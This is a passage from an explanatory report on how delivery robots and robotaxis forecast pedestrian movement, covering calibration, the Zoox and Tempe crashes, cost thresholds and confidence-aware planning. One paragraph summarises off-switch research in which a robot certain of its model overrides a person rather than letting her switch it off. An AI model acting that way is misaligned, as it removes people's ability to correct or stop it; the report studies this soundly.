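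More varied training data can make forecasts more accurate. *DeepUrban* (2026) reports that adding its drone recordings to a driving dataset cut forecast errors by up to 44%. This gives robot companies a reason to collect data in each new neighbourhood before trusting the model's confidence there.

### Different walkers and rare movements

How people walk also varies by group and time of day. In *PeRoI*, Agrawal, Ostermann-Myrau and colleagues (2025) compared walking speeds in three datasets. In JRDB, which a robot recorded in confined indoor and outdoor spaces, the median speed was only 0.25 metres per second because many people were standing or barely moving. In their own recordings from a path and a plaza, most people walked at an ordinary pace. In the study of 24 datasets, differences in average speed alone had a rank correlation of 0.62 with forecast error.

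A robot can be far too confident when people walk slightly faster than its model predicts. In the earlier Gaussian example, the crossing robot predicted that the woman would be 0.7 metres short of the conflict zone and calculated a 4% chance that she had already reached it. Suppose the robot moves to a railway station, where people walk 0.2 metres per second faster than the model predicts. Over 3.5 seconds they walk 0.7 metres further than predicted, so the real chance is about 50%, but the robot still calculates 4%.

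Some movements are so rare that errors in forecasting them barely change an overall calibration figure. The clearest measurement is in *A Unified Perspective*, where researchers used past forecast errors to size regions that would contain 90% of cars driving straight, a method called conformal prediction. The same regions contained only 67% of turning cars. To restore the intended coverage, the researchers had to enlarge the radius from about 20 metres to between 30 and 37, and supply an estimate of how different the turning cars would be. A robot that meets an unfamiliar kind of movement won't have that estimate.

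Pedestrian datasets have the same imbalance. *SceneAware* (2025) sorts their tracks into straight, turning, highly variable and circling, and finds the groups so uneven in size that overall scores can't show how well a model handles each one. Cleaning the data can make this worse. Agrawal and colleagues removed anyone who moved faster than 2.7 metres per second, as well as people who lingered or walked in loops. That is reasonable in a study of how walkers respond to robots, but a model trained only on the remaining tracks has no examples of people running for a bus or turning back for something they dropped.

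### People the robot cannot see, and people who react to it

The chi-squared test can't detect overconfidence caused by hidden people, because the robot makes no forecast for someone it hasn't seen, such as the child in Santa Monica before she ran out from behind the SUV. To measure this risk, a company would have to record how often people appear from behind obstacles, how close to the robot they are when they do, and whether the robot could have stopped.

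The robot's presence also changes how people walk. Agrawal and colleagues filmed two outdoor sites from above for 142 hours, with either no robot, one of three parked robots, or a four-legged robot that a person steered along a set route. They labelled each pedestrian's response by hand. Depending on the robot, between 26% and 34% of people changed course to avoid it, and between 2% and 8% went toward it. People were most likely to avoid the parked industrial platform and most likely to approach the four-legged robot.

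Standard training data contains almost no examples of a robot influencing how people move. The team counted only 28 such tracks among the 1,786 in JRDB. Their own dataset has 3,071, but only 260 tracks come from sessions with a moving robot, and most of the pedestrians were students and university staff.

Assuming that people keep away from robots isn't enough either. On these recordings, a social force model had an average error of 1.118 metres, and adding a force that pushed people away from the robot reduced it only to 1.117. A version that learned its forces from data reduced the error to 0.744, but it also learned how people in groups stay together, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to modelling the robot's effect on people.

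The few people who approach a robot are the most worrying when it must decide whether to yield. A model trained on people avoiding one another will tend to forecast, possibly with high confidence, that a curious passer-by will keep her distance. A company can also change people's behavior by changing when its robot yields. If it calibrates a model on months of trips in which the robot usually stopped, people may walk differently than they did in the recordings once the robot starts going first.

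### Why the rare errors are the hardest to check

Suppose a robot goes first in n independent encounters without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n.

A small experiment puts only a weak bound on the failure rate. If Cheraghi Pouria's simulated robot had finished all 44 scenarios in the ETH scene without a collision, its true collision rate could still have been nearly 7%. A company that wants to claim no more than one failure in a million encounters needs about three million encounters without a failure. One robot would need 41 years to reach that number at 200 encounters a day, an invented but plausible rate, and a fleet of 100 would need five months. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million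 encounters.

Those figures are optimistic, because real encounters are rarely independent. If a robot passes the same commuters on the same street each morning, its thousandth trip adds less evidence than its first. The old record is also weaker evidence after a software update, since the new version may fail where the old one didn't.

Even three million genuine encounters may include few of the cases that matter most. If one person in a thousand is running, the record includes about 3,000 runners. If the robot failed with none of them, its true failure rate with runners could still be one in a thousand, which is a thousand times the rate the company claims for people in general. Companies can stage more of these difficult encounters on a test track or in simulation, but the results then depend on whether the staged runners behave like real ones.

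### A robotaxi that expected a car to keep moving

On April 8, 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas. Nobody was hurt. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2025), which contains Zoox's account, describes the fault as an "inaccurately confident prediction". The fault could occur when the robotaxi was travelling at more than 40 mph and a car slowly pulled out of a driveway toward the robotaxi's lane, then stopped. The robotaxi might forecast that the car would continue into the lane, plan its path accordingly and be unable to respond in time when the car remained stopped.

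The other road user was a car, but the same mistake could happen with a pedestrian. A forecast that someone will leave the robot's path can be as dangerous as a forecast that she will not enter it. For example, a robot that is confident a woman will keep walking may plan to pass behind her. If she stops to read a message, she will still be in its path.

Zoox stopped all driverless operation after the crash. Two days later, after confirming in simulation that the problem arose only above 40 mph, it resumed service where its vehicles stayed below that speed. By April 17 it had installed corrected software on every vehicle on public roads, and on May 1 it filed the recall, which covered 270 vehicles. The affected software had been in use since August 2024, so the fleet had driven with the fault for up to eight months before the crash. Engineers reproduced the fault within a few days once they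 knew what to look for.

### What the car in Tempe forecast

In the 2018 Tempe crash, Uber's software lost its record of the pedestrian's past movement each time it reclassified her. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists the resulting forecasts.

Each time the software changed her label, it first predicted that she would stay still. If it then kept the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" long enough to build a new track, it predicted that she would travel along the next lane. It switched between these two predictions from 5.2 to 2.5 seconds before impact, and neither prediction put her in the car's path.

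A car travelling at 45 mph needs about 42 metres to stop if it builds up to the system's maximum braking at the maximum rate its designers allowed. At a constant 45 mph, it covers that distance in 2.1 seconds. So for about three and a half seconds after the radar first detected the woman, the car could have stopped in time without exceeding its own limits, but it had no forecast indicating that it needed to.

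The NTSB's account gives no probabilities for these forecasts, so nobody can test their calibration. The car still behaved as if each one were certain. The repeated changes of label were a sign that the software hadn't reliably identified what it was tracking, but they didn't make the car slow down in case she crossed.

Her crossing there was also foreseeable. According to the NTSB, the median had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath, although signs directed pedestrians to the crosswalk 380 feet away. The city later replaced the bricks with rocks that are difficult to walk on. But the software assigned pedestrians a likely destination only when they were near a crosswalk.

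Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told investigators its revised software would have identified the woman correctly and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This is good evidence that the engineers had fixed the faults behind this crash, but much weaker evidence of how the new software would handle a pedestrian whose behavior they hadn't already studied.

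## Weighing a short delay against a possible collision

A robot that is 99.9% confident its path is clear will be wrong in about one encounter out of a thousand if its confidence is calibrated. Whether that is good enough depends on what the robot gains by going first and how badly it hurts someone when it is wrong.

### The break-even probability

Let D be the cost of yielding, which is mostly delay. Let q be the probability that, if the robot goes, the person enters the conflict zone and the robot hits her, and let H be the average cost of the harm when that happens. The expected cost of going is then q × H, and going is the cheaper choice only if

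q < D/H

Suppose, for illustration, that yielding delays the robot by 3 seconds, worth $0.02, and that a collision causes an injury costing $20,000. The robot should then yield if q is above 0.02/20,000, or one in a million. If it is 99.9% confident and would hit the woman whenever its forecast was wrong, q is one in a thousand, which is a thousand times the threshold. Going ahead would save $0.02 in delay but add an average of $20 in injury costs.

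Most collisions with a slow, light robot cause a bruise or nothing at all. If the average harm is $50, the threshold rises to 4 in 10,000. A confidence of 99.9% leaves a 1 in 1,000 chance of error, which still exceeds the threshold, but only by a factor of 2.5. The robot at the crossing is 95% confident, which leaves a 1 in 20 chance of error, or 125 times the threshold.

These figures roughly match those the US government uses. The US Department of Transportation's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026) values travel time at $21.80 per person per hour, or 1.8 cents for three seconds. According to a table from Caltrans, California's transport department, federal guidance doubles the value for time spent waiting for public transport.

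USDOT's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now values a death at $14.2 million. *Crash Cost Methodology* (2026), from FMCSA, the federal agency that regulates trucks and buses, values injuries as fractions of that figure, from 0.003 for a minor injury to 0.593 for a critical one. It then adds medical bills, lost work and other economic costs, which the official figures below leave out.

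| Harm in a collision | Value | Highest acceptable q for a $0.02 delay |
|---|---|---|
| Slow, light robot (illustrative average) | $50 | 4 in 10,000 |
| Injury (illustrative) | $20,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Minor injury (official) | $42,600 | 1 in 2.1 million |
| Serious injury (official) | $1.49 million | 1 in 75 million |
| Death (official) | $14.2 million | 1 in 710 million |

The official values of time are for travellers, and a delivery robot carries no one. Its delay makes the customer wait and uses up some of the robot's working time for the company, which together may be worth more or less than two cents. If the robot also holds up ten people walking behind it, their time alone is worth about 18 cents.

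### The point of no return

So far, the robot has hit the woman every time its forecast was wrong. In practice it keeps watching her and can brake. If f is the probability that the forecast is wrong, and r is the share of wrong forecasts in which the robot still stops in time, then

q = f × (1 − r)

If r is 99.9%, the robot can meet the one-in-a-million threshold even when its forecast is wrong once in a thousand encounters, so 99.9% confidence, which was a thousand times too low before, is now just enough.

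By the same arithmetic, the light robot could go ahead even if its forecasts were wrong 40% of the time. But it would then repeatedly drive toward people and stop just short of them, and the $50 doesn't include the alarm this would cause.

How late a robot can brake depends mainly on its speed. Fraichard (2007), in *A Short Paper about Motion Safety*, gives the stopping distance as v²/2a, where v is the speed and a the deceleration. For the crossing robot, that is 23 centimetres, so if it is 20 centimetres from a wall and has no room to swerve, it will hit the wall. *Inevitable collision states* introduced the term in its title for situations in which a collision will eventually happen whatever the robot does.

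A moving obstacle is dangerous from further away. If a person walks straight at the robot at 1.4 metres per second and doesn't stop, the robot has to brake and then reverse at her speed. The distance in Fraichard's formula becomes (v + her speed)²/2a, which is 86 centimetres.

LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, points out that the states from which a robot cannot avoid a collision are almost the same as the obstacles at low speeds, but spread rapidly as speed increases. LaValle adds that there is no practical way to compute these states accurately for most robots. People make the problem harder because nobody knows exactly where they will go. Beckert, Pereira and Althoff warn that probabilistic forecasts cannot strictly guarantee safety when someone moves unexpectedly.

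For about the first 1.8 seconds, the crossing robot can still stop short of the conflict zone, so deciding to go only means continuing to approach. It should therefore base its final decision on the q it calculates just before that time runs out, rather than the q from its first forecast. If the woman had been hurrying for her bus from the start, she would be 63 centimetres further along by then, and the robot's sensors would almost certainly detect the difference. The main remaining risk is that she speeds up afterwards.

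*A Two-Stage Optimization-based Motion Planner for Safe Urban Driving* (2020) describes a driving system that limits the probability of collision instead of ruling out every inevitable collision state. The system's forecasts can therefore differ from what other road users do. The paper suggests replanning often, so that the car acts on recent observations and has little uncertainty about the next moment.

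A robot can also check at every step whether it has a way to avoid a collision, which *Towards Cooperative Motion Planning for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2017) calls "plan B". When two vehicles' paths cross and the automated one is going first, the other can cause a collision only by speeding up. So the automated vehicle needs to be able to either speed up too and still get through first, or stop before the other reaches it.

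Once it is too late to stop, the crossing robot might still be able to speed up. If it gained 1 metre per second every second, it would clear the zone in 1.2 seconds instead of 1.7, and the woman would have to move at about 2.5 metres per second, instead of 1.8, to reach the zone before the robot left it. But the robot would be moving at 2.7 metres per second by the time it left, and if it hit someone at that speed, it would have more than three times its original kinetic energy.

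A company could easily overestimate r by measuring it in braking tests with a dummy that the robot tracks perfectly. Whatever makes a forecast wrong may also delay the braking, as it did in Tempe.

A robot can also have a good safety record when r is low. Fraichard reviewed museum guide robots and an automated wheelchair that had worked in crowds without noticeable collision problems. Their software ignored basic safety conditions, and some of it treated moving people as stationary. Fraichard conjectured that the people around the machines had done all the avoiding, and that there could have been collisions if those people had been blind.

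### Waiting for another observation

While the robot can still stop, it can often delay its decision at little cost. Suppose the light robot estimates a 5% chance that the woman will hurry, and it would hit her if it went and she hurried. If it has to choose now, going would cost $2.50 on average and yielding would cost 2 cents, so it yields.

Suppose the robot can instead slow slightly, losing half a second worth 0.3 cents, and then tell whether she is hurrying. It yields in the 5% of cases where she is and goes in the rest. The average cost is 0.3 cents plus 5% of 2 cents, or 0.4 cents, a fifth of the 2 cents it costs to yield straight away.

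Real observations are less reliable. If the extra look misses a hurrying pedestrian one time in a thousand, q is still about 5 in 100,000 after a reassuring look. That is low enough for the light robot to go, and the average cost of waiting rises only to about 0.65 cents. But the same q is 50 times too high for a robot that would cause a $20,000 injury. That robot should yield whatever it sees, so the extra look can't change its decision and isn't worth waiting for.

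Research on whether AI systems would let people switch them off uses similar reasoning. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, consider a robot that can act at once or first let a person decide whether to switch it off. Suppose its action has a 90% chance of being worth $10 to her and a 10% chance of costing her $40. Acting at once is worth $5 on average, but letting her decide is worth $9 if she knows the outcome and chooses well. If the robot is certain of the action's value, it gains nothing by letting her decide, and if it also expects her to make mistakes, it does better by overriding her. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that a robot dealing with an imperfectly rational person will defer only if it is uncertain. But uncertainty isn't always enough to make a robot defer. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*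 (2024), the robot and a rational person have different information, and the robot's best policy can be not to defer. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, found that a robot obeys too rarely when its model omits some of the things a person cares about. This work concerns uncertainty about what people want, not where they will walk, so it can't be used to set how wide a gap a robot should leave. In both cases, though, a machine that is certain of its model will calculate no benefit from deferring, even when the model is wrong.

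### When the model may not apply

The collision probability also depends on whether the robot's model fits the person in front of it. Let e be the chance that it doesn't, q_m the collision probability according to the model, and q_0 the collision probability when the model doesn't apply. Then

q = (1 − e) × q_m + e × q_0

Suppose q_m is one in a million, e is 2% and q_0 is 10%. The first term is about one in a million and the second is 2 in 1,000, so q is about 2 in 1,000. That is 2,000 times the threshold for the $20,000 injury and five times the threshold for the light robot. If engineers refined the model until q_m was one in a billion, q would still be about 2 in 1,000, so the model's stated confidence hardly affects q.

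For q to fall to one in a million, e would have to be below 1 in 100,000, even if the model were perfect whenever it applied. By the 3/n rule, a company would need about 300,000 independent encounters without a model failure to support the claim that e is that low.

Better braking may be easier. If the robot could stop in 99.9% of the cases where a model failure would otherwise lead to a collision, q_0 would fall from 10% to 1 in 10,000 and q to about 3 in a million. That is still three times the limit for the $20,000 injury, but more than a hundred times below the limit for the light robot.

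Nobody can check a stated risk of one in a million without millions of encounters, so a figure that small comes mostly from the model's own assumptions. This is a reason for the formula to account for model failure separately, even though doing so would count the same risk twice if the model's probability were well calibrated.

The 2% and the 10% are guesses too, and e varies from person to person. The model is more likely to fail for a child chasing a ball than for a commuter walking to a station. But even a rough estimate of e is better than leaving it out, which amounts to setting it to zero.

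### Limits on probability and measures of tail risk

Many planners use a chance constraint instead of expected cost. They reject any path with a collision probability above a fixed limit, such as 1%. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, consider this suitable for events that either happen or don't, but object that it ignores how bad the outcomes are. A 1% limit would apply equally to a bump from a delivery robot and a collision with a robotaxi at 40 mph. The threshold D/H is also a limit on probability, but it gets stricter as the harm increases.

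Majumdar and Pavone show how a closely related measure, value at risk, can go wrong. Value at risk is the lowest cost that a plan has no more than a chosen probability of exceeding. In their example, one plan costs 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. Another costs 1, 1.99 or 10 billion, with the same probabilities. If the chosen probability is 30%, the worst 20% of outcomes don't affect the measure, so the plans score 2 and 1.99. A robot using it would choose the second plan, despite its 20% chance of costing 10 billion.

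Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, avoids this by averaging the costs of the worst outcomes. Over the worst 30%, the first plan averages about 2.7 and the second about 6.7 billion. Majumdar and Pavone recommend a family of measures that includes CVaR, and note that international banking regulators replaced value at risk with CVaR in 2014.

At the crossing, CVaR makes the robot more cautious. If the robot considers only the worst 1% of outcomes, a one-in-a-million chance of a $20,000 injury counts as $2 instead of 2 cents. In general, if it averages over the worst share α, and q is smaller than α, it should go only if

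q < α × D/H

With an α of 1%, the threshold for the $20,000 injury falls to one in 100 million. As α approaches zero, the robot considers only the worst case. Majumdar and Pavone remark that a car required never to crash "would never leave the garage".

CVaR also partly protects against a bad model. Averaging over the worst 1% gives the same answer as assuming that bad outcomes could be up to 100 times as likely as forecast. But in the earlier example, doubt about the model made a collision 2,000 times as likely. And if a misspecified model gives a collision zero probability, multiplying by 100 still gives zero. So even a robot that uses CVaR needs a separate allowance for model failure.

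CVaR can also be inconsistent over time, which is awkward for a robot that replans many times a second. The robot may reject a plan now that it would accept a moment later, whatever happened in between. Majumdar and Pavone solve this by applying the measure one step at a time, although the resulting figure is harder to interpret.

### Who bears the risk, and what money leaves out

Expected cost adds everyone's gains and losses together, but the people who benefit from a faster robot usually aren't the people it might hit. If a fleet of 100 robots, each with 200 encounters a day, always went first with a q of exactly one in a million, it would avoid 7.3 million delays a year, worth $146,000, and injure about seven people, at a cost of $146,000. The savings would equal the cost of the injuries, but they would go to the company and its customers rather than the pedestrians who were hurt.

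A designer could respond by giving harm to bystanders extra weight, for example by requiring q to be below a tenth of D/H. The designer could also cap the risk to any one pedestrian, however long the delay. Both choices are judgments about fairness that can't be derived from the arithmetic, and the law already makes some of these judgments by giving pedestrians priority.

The money values are also open to dispute, because the pedestrian at the crossing hasn't agreed to any trade between money and risk. According to a 2024 US Coast Guard memo, the $13.2 million value of a statistical life reflects what people will pay to reduce small risks, such as $132 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, and doesn't put a price on any particular person.

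Different methods also give very different values. The National Safety Council's *Costs of Motor-Vehicle Injuries* counts mainly lost earnings, medical bills, administration and vehicle damage, and puts a death at $2.05 million, about a seventh of USDOT's figure. In 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission issued guidance that valued children's lives at twice the adult figure. The economist W. Kip Viscusi objected that there was "no sound rationale" for this, as quoted in a Federal Register notice (2026). The commission withdrew the guidance in February 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*.

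These disputes change the threshold by a factor of two or seven, but 99.9% confidence leaves a chance of error a thousand times too high. If the robot can't stop after a wrong prediction, going ahead at that confidence to save two cents is justified only if a collision costs less than $20. Nobody in these disputes values an injury that low. The braking rate r and the model doubt e can change the answer far more than these disputes do.

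The rule can still let a robot move even though almost any collision could kill someone in principle, because H is the average harm from a collision. If every collision were fatal, the robot could move only when q was below 1 in 710 million, which no company can show. If one in a million collisions with the light robot were fatal, that would add $14.20 to its $50 and lower the threshold only from 4 to about 3 in 10,000. Yielding also carries some risk, since a person may run into a robot that stops suddenly, and the expected harm from stopping belongs in D.

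The delay can also be much longer than three seconds. On a packed sidewalk, a robot that yields to everyone may never arrive, and so lose the whole delivery. If the delivery is worth $5, the threshold for a $20,000 injury rises to 1 in 4,000. But only future delay should count, so the time a robot has already lost doesn't justify taking a bigger risk with the next person.

Usually the robot can also slow down, which reduces the harm a collision would do and the distance the robot needs to stop. At half its speed, the crossing robot can stop in 6 centimetres instead of 23, but it takes 3 seconds to cross the conflict zone instead of 1.5, which gives the woman more time to reach it. It may do better to approach slowly, check where she is at the last moment when it can still stop, and speed up to cross only if she is far enough away.

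## Lowering trust in the model when a person departs from it

A robot can compare each step a person takes with what its model predicted and lower its confidence in the model when the two disagree, so it doesn't have to rely on a fixed guess about how often the model fails. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) showed how to do this with a single number, β, which the robot keeps re-estimating as it watches the person.

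### How β describes a walker

The method treats a walker as someone who usually, but not always, takes the step that best advances her toward a goal. The probability that she takes step u is

P(u) = e^(βQ(u)) / Σ e^(βQ(u′))

The sum is over every step u she could take. Q(u) is −1 times the total of the step's length and the distance that would then remain to the goal, so detours score lower.

Suppose she can step half a metre forward, left, right or back, and her goal is far ahead. A sideways step scores about 0.5 lower than a forward one, and a backward step scores 1 lower. If β is 10, she has about a 99% chance of stepping forward and a 0.7% chance of stepping to each side. If β is 0.05, all four steps have probabilities between 24% and 26%, so knowing her goal barely helps the robot predict where she will go.

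Researchers traditionally call β the rationality coefficient, because a low value describes someone who acts at random. Fisac and colleagues instead use it to measure how much the robot can trust its model. A woman who walks around a coffee spill is behaving sensibly, but a model that doesn't include the spill won't predict her path.

### Updating the belief

The robot keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β. After each of the person's steps, it uses Bayes' rule to shift probability toward the values under which that step was more likely.

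Two values are enough to show how this works. Say the robot starts out 90% sure that its model fits and gives the other 10% to near-random motion. The woman then takes a step that has a probability of 0.02 under the model and 0.2 under near-random motion. The robot's belief that the model fits becomes

(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.2) ≈ 0.47

A second step that departs from the model lowers trust in it to about 8%. The forecast averages the two possibilities, weighted by this trust, so the probability of another such step rises from 4% at the start to 11% after the first and 19% after the second. As the forecast spreads out, the planner has to keep the robot further from the person, because it rejects any path with more than a 1% chance of collision at any moment.

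That 1% limit was for a tiny drone in a laboratory. It is 10,000 times the break-even limit for a $20,000 injury, so a heavier robot would need a much lower limit or very reliable braking. The planner also checks each moment separately, so a path with a 0.9% risk at each of ten moments passes, although its total risk could be as high as 9%. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this is optimistic and rely on constant replanning to catch a growing risk.

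After a long run of ordinary steps, the robot's belief in the model can be slow to fall. If it has reached 99.9%, two odd steps lower it only to 91%. The robot therefore has to give old evidence less weight. Bajcsy (2022), in *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, does this by assuming a small chance, before each observation, that β has reset to its starting distribution. If that chance is 5% and the robot originally considered both possibilities equally likely, its belief can't exceed 97.5% before an observation, and two odd steps lower it to 26%.

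### The coffee spill and the unknown goal

To test the method, Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them while a simulated drone flew through the same space. They compared the adaptive drone with two drones that kept β fixed, one at 10 (high trust in the model) and the other at 0.05 (almost no trust).

When people walked straight to a goal that the drone knew about, all three drones did about equally well. When people walked around a coffee spill that the drone didn't know about, the adaptive drone almost always kept a safe distance, while the other two came closer to people and arrived later. When people visited two known goals and then an unknown one, all three drones kept similar distances, but the adaptive one was several seconds faster.

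The people's movements were recorded beforehand, so they couldn't have avoided the drone the way Fraichard suspected people had avoided museum robots. But motion capture supplied each person's position about 235 times a second, which a sidewalk robot can't count on. The team had also staged every departure from the model.

### Several people at once

*A Scalable Framework For Real-Time Multi-Robot, Multi-Human Collision Avoidance* (Bajcsy, Herbert and colleagues, 2018) extended the method to groups. The robots forecast each person's movement separately and combine the collision risks as if people moved independently. If the chance of hitting each of two people is 0.6%, the chance of hitting at least one is about 1.2%, which is high enough for the planner to reject the path.

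The model ignores how people affect each other's movements, but the team expected β to compensate. When two volunteers had to walk around each other in a test with two drones, the forecasts spread out, and one drone waited until a volunteer had passed. In a simulation, five robots reached their goals among ten pedestrians.

In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) ran the method on a graphics processor, which produced about 125 forecasts a second for one person and 11 a second for five. In a room of 9.6 by 5.4 metres, the wide forecasts filled most of the free space and the robot became too cautious. To free up space, the team ruled out fast movement for anyone standing still, but this also makes the robot more confident that a person waiting at a kerb will stay there. The robot still had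 near misses, which the team attributed to tracking errors and to people behaving differently from the model.

### The reachable set as a fallback

A robot with no model of a person's behavior that it can trust can fall back on the reachable set, which requires only a limit on how fast the person can move. If her top speed is v and she can turn instantly, after t seconds she could be anywhere in a circle of radius v × t. At 2.5 metres per second, the circle covers 20 square metres after one second and 79 after two. After 3.5 seconds, when the robot at the crossing would leave the conflict zone, it covers 240 square metres, almost the area of a tennis court.

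*Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance* (Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2019) connected the reachable set to the β method. As Bajcsy's thesis explains, the forecast gives some probability to every position the person could reach, however high β is. A planner that accepted no collision risk would therefore avoid the whole reachable set.

A planner with a 1% limit on collision risk does not necessarily yield, even when β is very low. Suppose the robot at the crossing treats the woman as equally likely to be anywhere in the circle she could reach, and would hit her only if she were within a patch of about one square metre around it. She could first reach the conflict zone after 2.2 seconds, when the circle already covers almost 100 square metres. The calculated risk would stay below 1% throughout, so the robot could go precisely because it had so little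 idea where she would be. Spreading out a forecast makes a robot more cautious only up to a point, so a robot that has lost confidence in its model also needs a lower risk limit or a switch to the reachable set.

### Dropping only the very unlikely actions

Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019) proposed a compromise in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, in which the robot uses its model only to rule out actions the person is very unlikely to take. It then treats the remaining actions as equally possible and calculates everywhere they could lead. It also updates its belief about the person's goal after each imagined step, so that her later steps have to be consistent with her earlier ones.

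In simulations Bajcsy describes, the trimmed set covered about 45% of the full reachable set, about twice as much as an ordinary Bayesian forecast did. But the trimmed set contained the person's actual path more reliably when the model was wrong.

The researchers also tried all three methods on a wheeled robot. Its model included two possible goals for a person, who instead walked toward a point midway between them. With the full reachable set, the robot kept so far away that it left the test area. With the Bayesian forecast, it collided with the person because the forecast kept showing her turning toward one goal or the other. With the trimmed set, it changed course early and got past her. However, the Bayesian forecast in this test updated only the belief about her goal, not β, so the result doesn't show that trimming works better than adjusting β.

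The trimmed set also takes a lot of computation when the model has many goals, because the robot has to track a belief about each one. The published tests used two goals.

### A person who suddenly turns

Suppose a woman is walking at 1.4 metres per second alongside the robot's route, 3 metres from it. She suddenly turns at a right angle and heads across the route.

With the β method, the robot keeps its speed until she turns. If it observes ten steps a second and her turn produces the two unlikely steps from the earlier example, its trust in the model falls to 8% in 0.2 seconds. She needs another 1.9 seconds to reach the route, and the robot can stop in about 0.3 seconds. But if she had been walking half a metre from the route, she would reach it about 0.16 seconds after that drop, when the robot was only halfway through braking.

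The full reachable set included the turn from the start, so the robot doesn't need to detect it. However, at 2.5 metres per second she could reach the route in 1.2 seconds, so much of the path ahead is off limits even while she is only walking beside it. The robot may have to stop or drop back for someone who never turns.

Whether the trimmed set includes the turn depends on its cut-off. In Bajcsy's model, a person's heading follows a bell curve centred on the direction of her goal, with a standard deviation of 45 degrees, and the simulations dropped headings with a probability density below 0.02. By that formula, a robot that is sure of her goal still allows for any heading within about 115 degrees of it. That range includes the right-angle turn, so this robot would probably hold back too, but it excludes turning straight around to pick up a dropped glove. A cut-off of 0.2 would narrow the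 range to about 61 degrees, which excludes the right-angle turn but still includes a diagonal one that reaches the route slightly later.

### When the evidence comes too late

The robot can lower its trust in the model only after the person has done something the model didn't predict. Bajcsy calculated that, even in the best case, a robot in a simulated bookshop would take 0.9 to 2.7 seconds to recognize that a person didn't fit its model, depending on where the person was. At an ordinary walking pace, the person would cover 1.3 to 3.8 metres in that time.

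Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, simulate a driverless car turning left while an oncoming car may either go straight or turn. The driverless car plans for both possibilities at first, then commits to the one it considers likely. When it considered both equally likely at first and committed after a third of a second, this was too soon, and the two cars collided, overlapping by an average of 0.76 metres. The team then calculated the longest time the car might need to become 90% sure what the other driver would do, and had it plan for both possibilities until then. The cars stayed about half a metre apart, and the driverless car still made more progress than one that guarded against both possibilities throughout. This method works only if the other driver does one of the two things in the model.

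Some people behave as the model predicts until it is too late for the robot to stop. Someone who waits at a kerb and then steps out takes no unlikely steps beforehand that would lower the robot's trust in the model. Other dangerous changes don't count as departures at all. In the model that Fisac and colleagues tested, a person chooses a direction, and the robot estimates her speed separately from a running average. If the woman at the crossing starts hurrying straight toward her bus, she is still going in the direction the model predicts, so β stays high, and the running average takes time to reflect her new speed.

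Trust can also be slow to return. Bansal and colleagues considered a robot that was 90% sure a person was moving at random when she was walking straight. It took 3.2 to 11.2 seconds to become 90% sure that she was walking straight. A robot that loses trust in its model because of a sensor glitch could therefore hold back for several seconds with no one in its way.

### Wrong goals that look like noise

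A low β indicates that the robot's model fits badly, but a model with the wrong goals can fit fairly well. Suppose the person who walked midway between two known goals had each goal 45 degrees off her path. A half-metre step straight ahead would bring her about 35 centimetres closer to both, so she would look like a slightly careless walker heading for one of them. The robot may estimate a middling β and keep forecasting that she will veer left or right, while giving too little probability to the space directly in front of her.

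*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) applies the same idea to robot arms that learn what people want. Bobu and colleagues argue that a robot should check whether any of its hypotheses is right, as well as which is most likely. But they concede that the robot can mistake a missing hypothesis for slight noise, especially when it has many hypotheses. The same could happen with pedestrians, because adding possible goals makes the model less likely to be wrong but makes its errors harder to notice. Lu and colleagues gave their robot 21 possible goals in one room, and with that many, almost any heading leads roughly toward one of them.

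### Monitors for other forecasting models

Most neural networks have no β to adjust, so researchers have built separate monitors for them. In *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, Guo and Su (2026) warn that these networks often fail silently, meaning that their accuracy collapses while their forecasts still look plausible and their stated uncertainty doesn't rise. Their monitor tracks the forecast errors and raises an alarm once it has enough evidence that the pattern of errors has changed. Guo and Su prove limits on its delay and its rate of false alarms, and test it on three driving datasets.

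The delay matters even with such a guarantee. A similar monitor in *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) took 8.2 time steps on average to detect a change when its designers knew what the new errors would look like, and 12.4 when they didn't. If each step lasted a tenth of a second, a pedestrian would walk about 1.1 metres before the alarm in the first case and 1.7 in the second. Conformal methods can instead widen the robot's margins as errors grow. In *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (2025), when a fifth of the simulated pedestrians rushed, the rate of successful trips fell about half as much with this approach as with most rival methods.

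A monitor that raises too many alarms can leave a robot with no forecast. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) describes a system that needs, for example, 50 valid body poses in a row to predict how someone will move. If it rejected 5% of camera images as unfamiliar, it would have no forecast 92% of the time. The system therefore fills the gaps with poses from an earlier forecast. This keeps the robot working but affects its safety guarantee.

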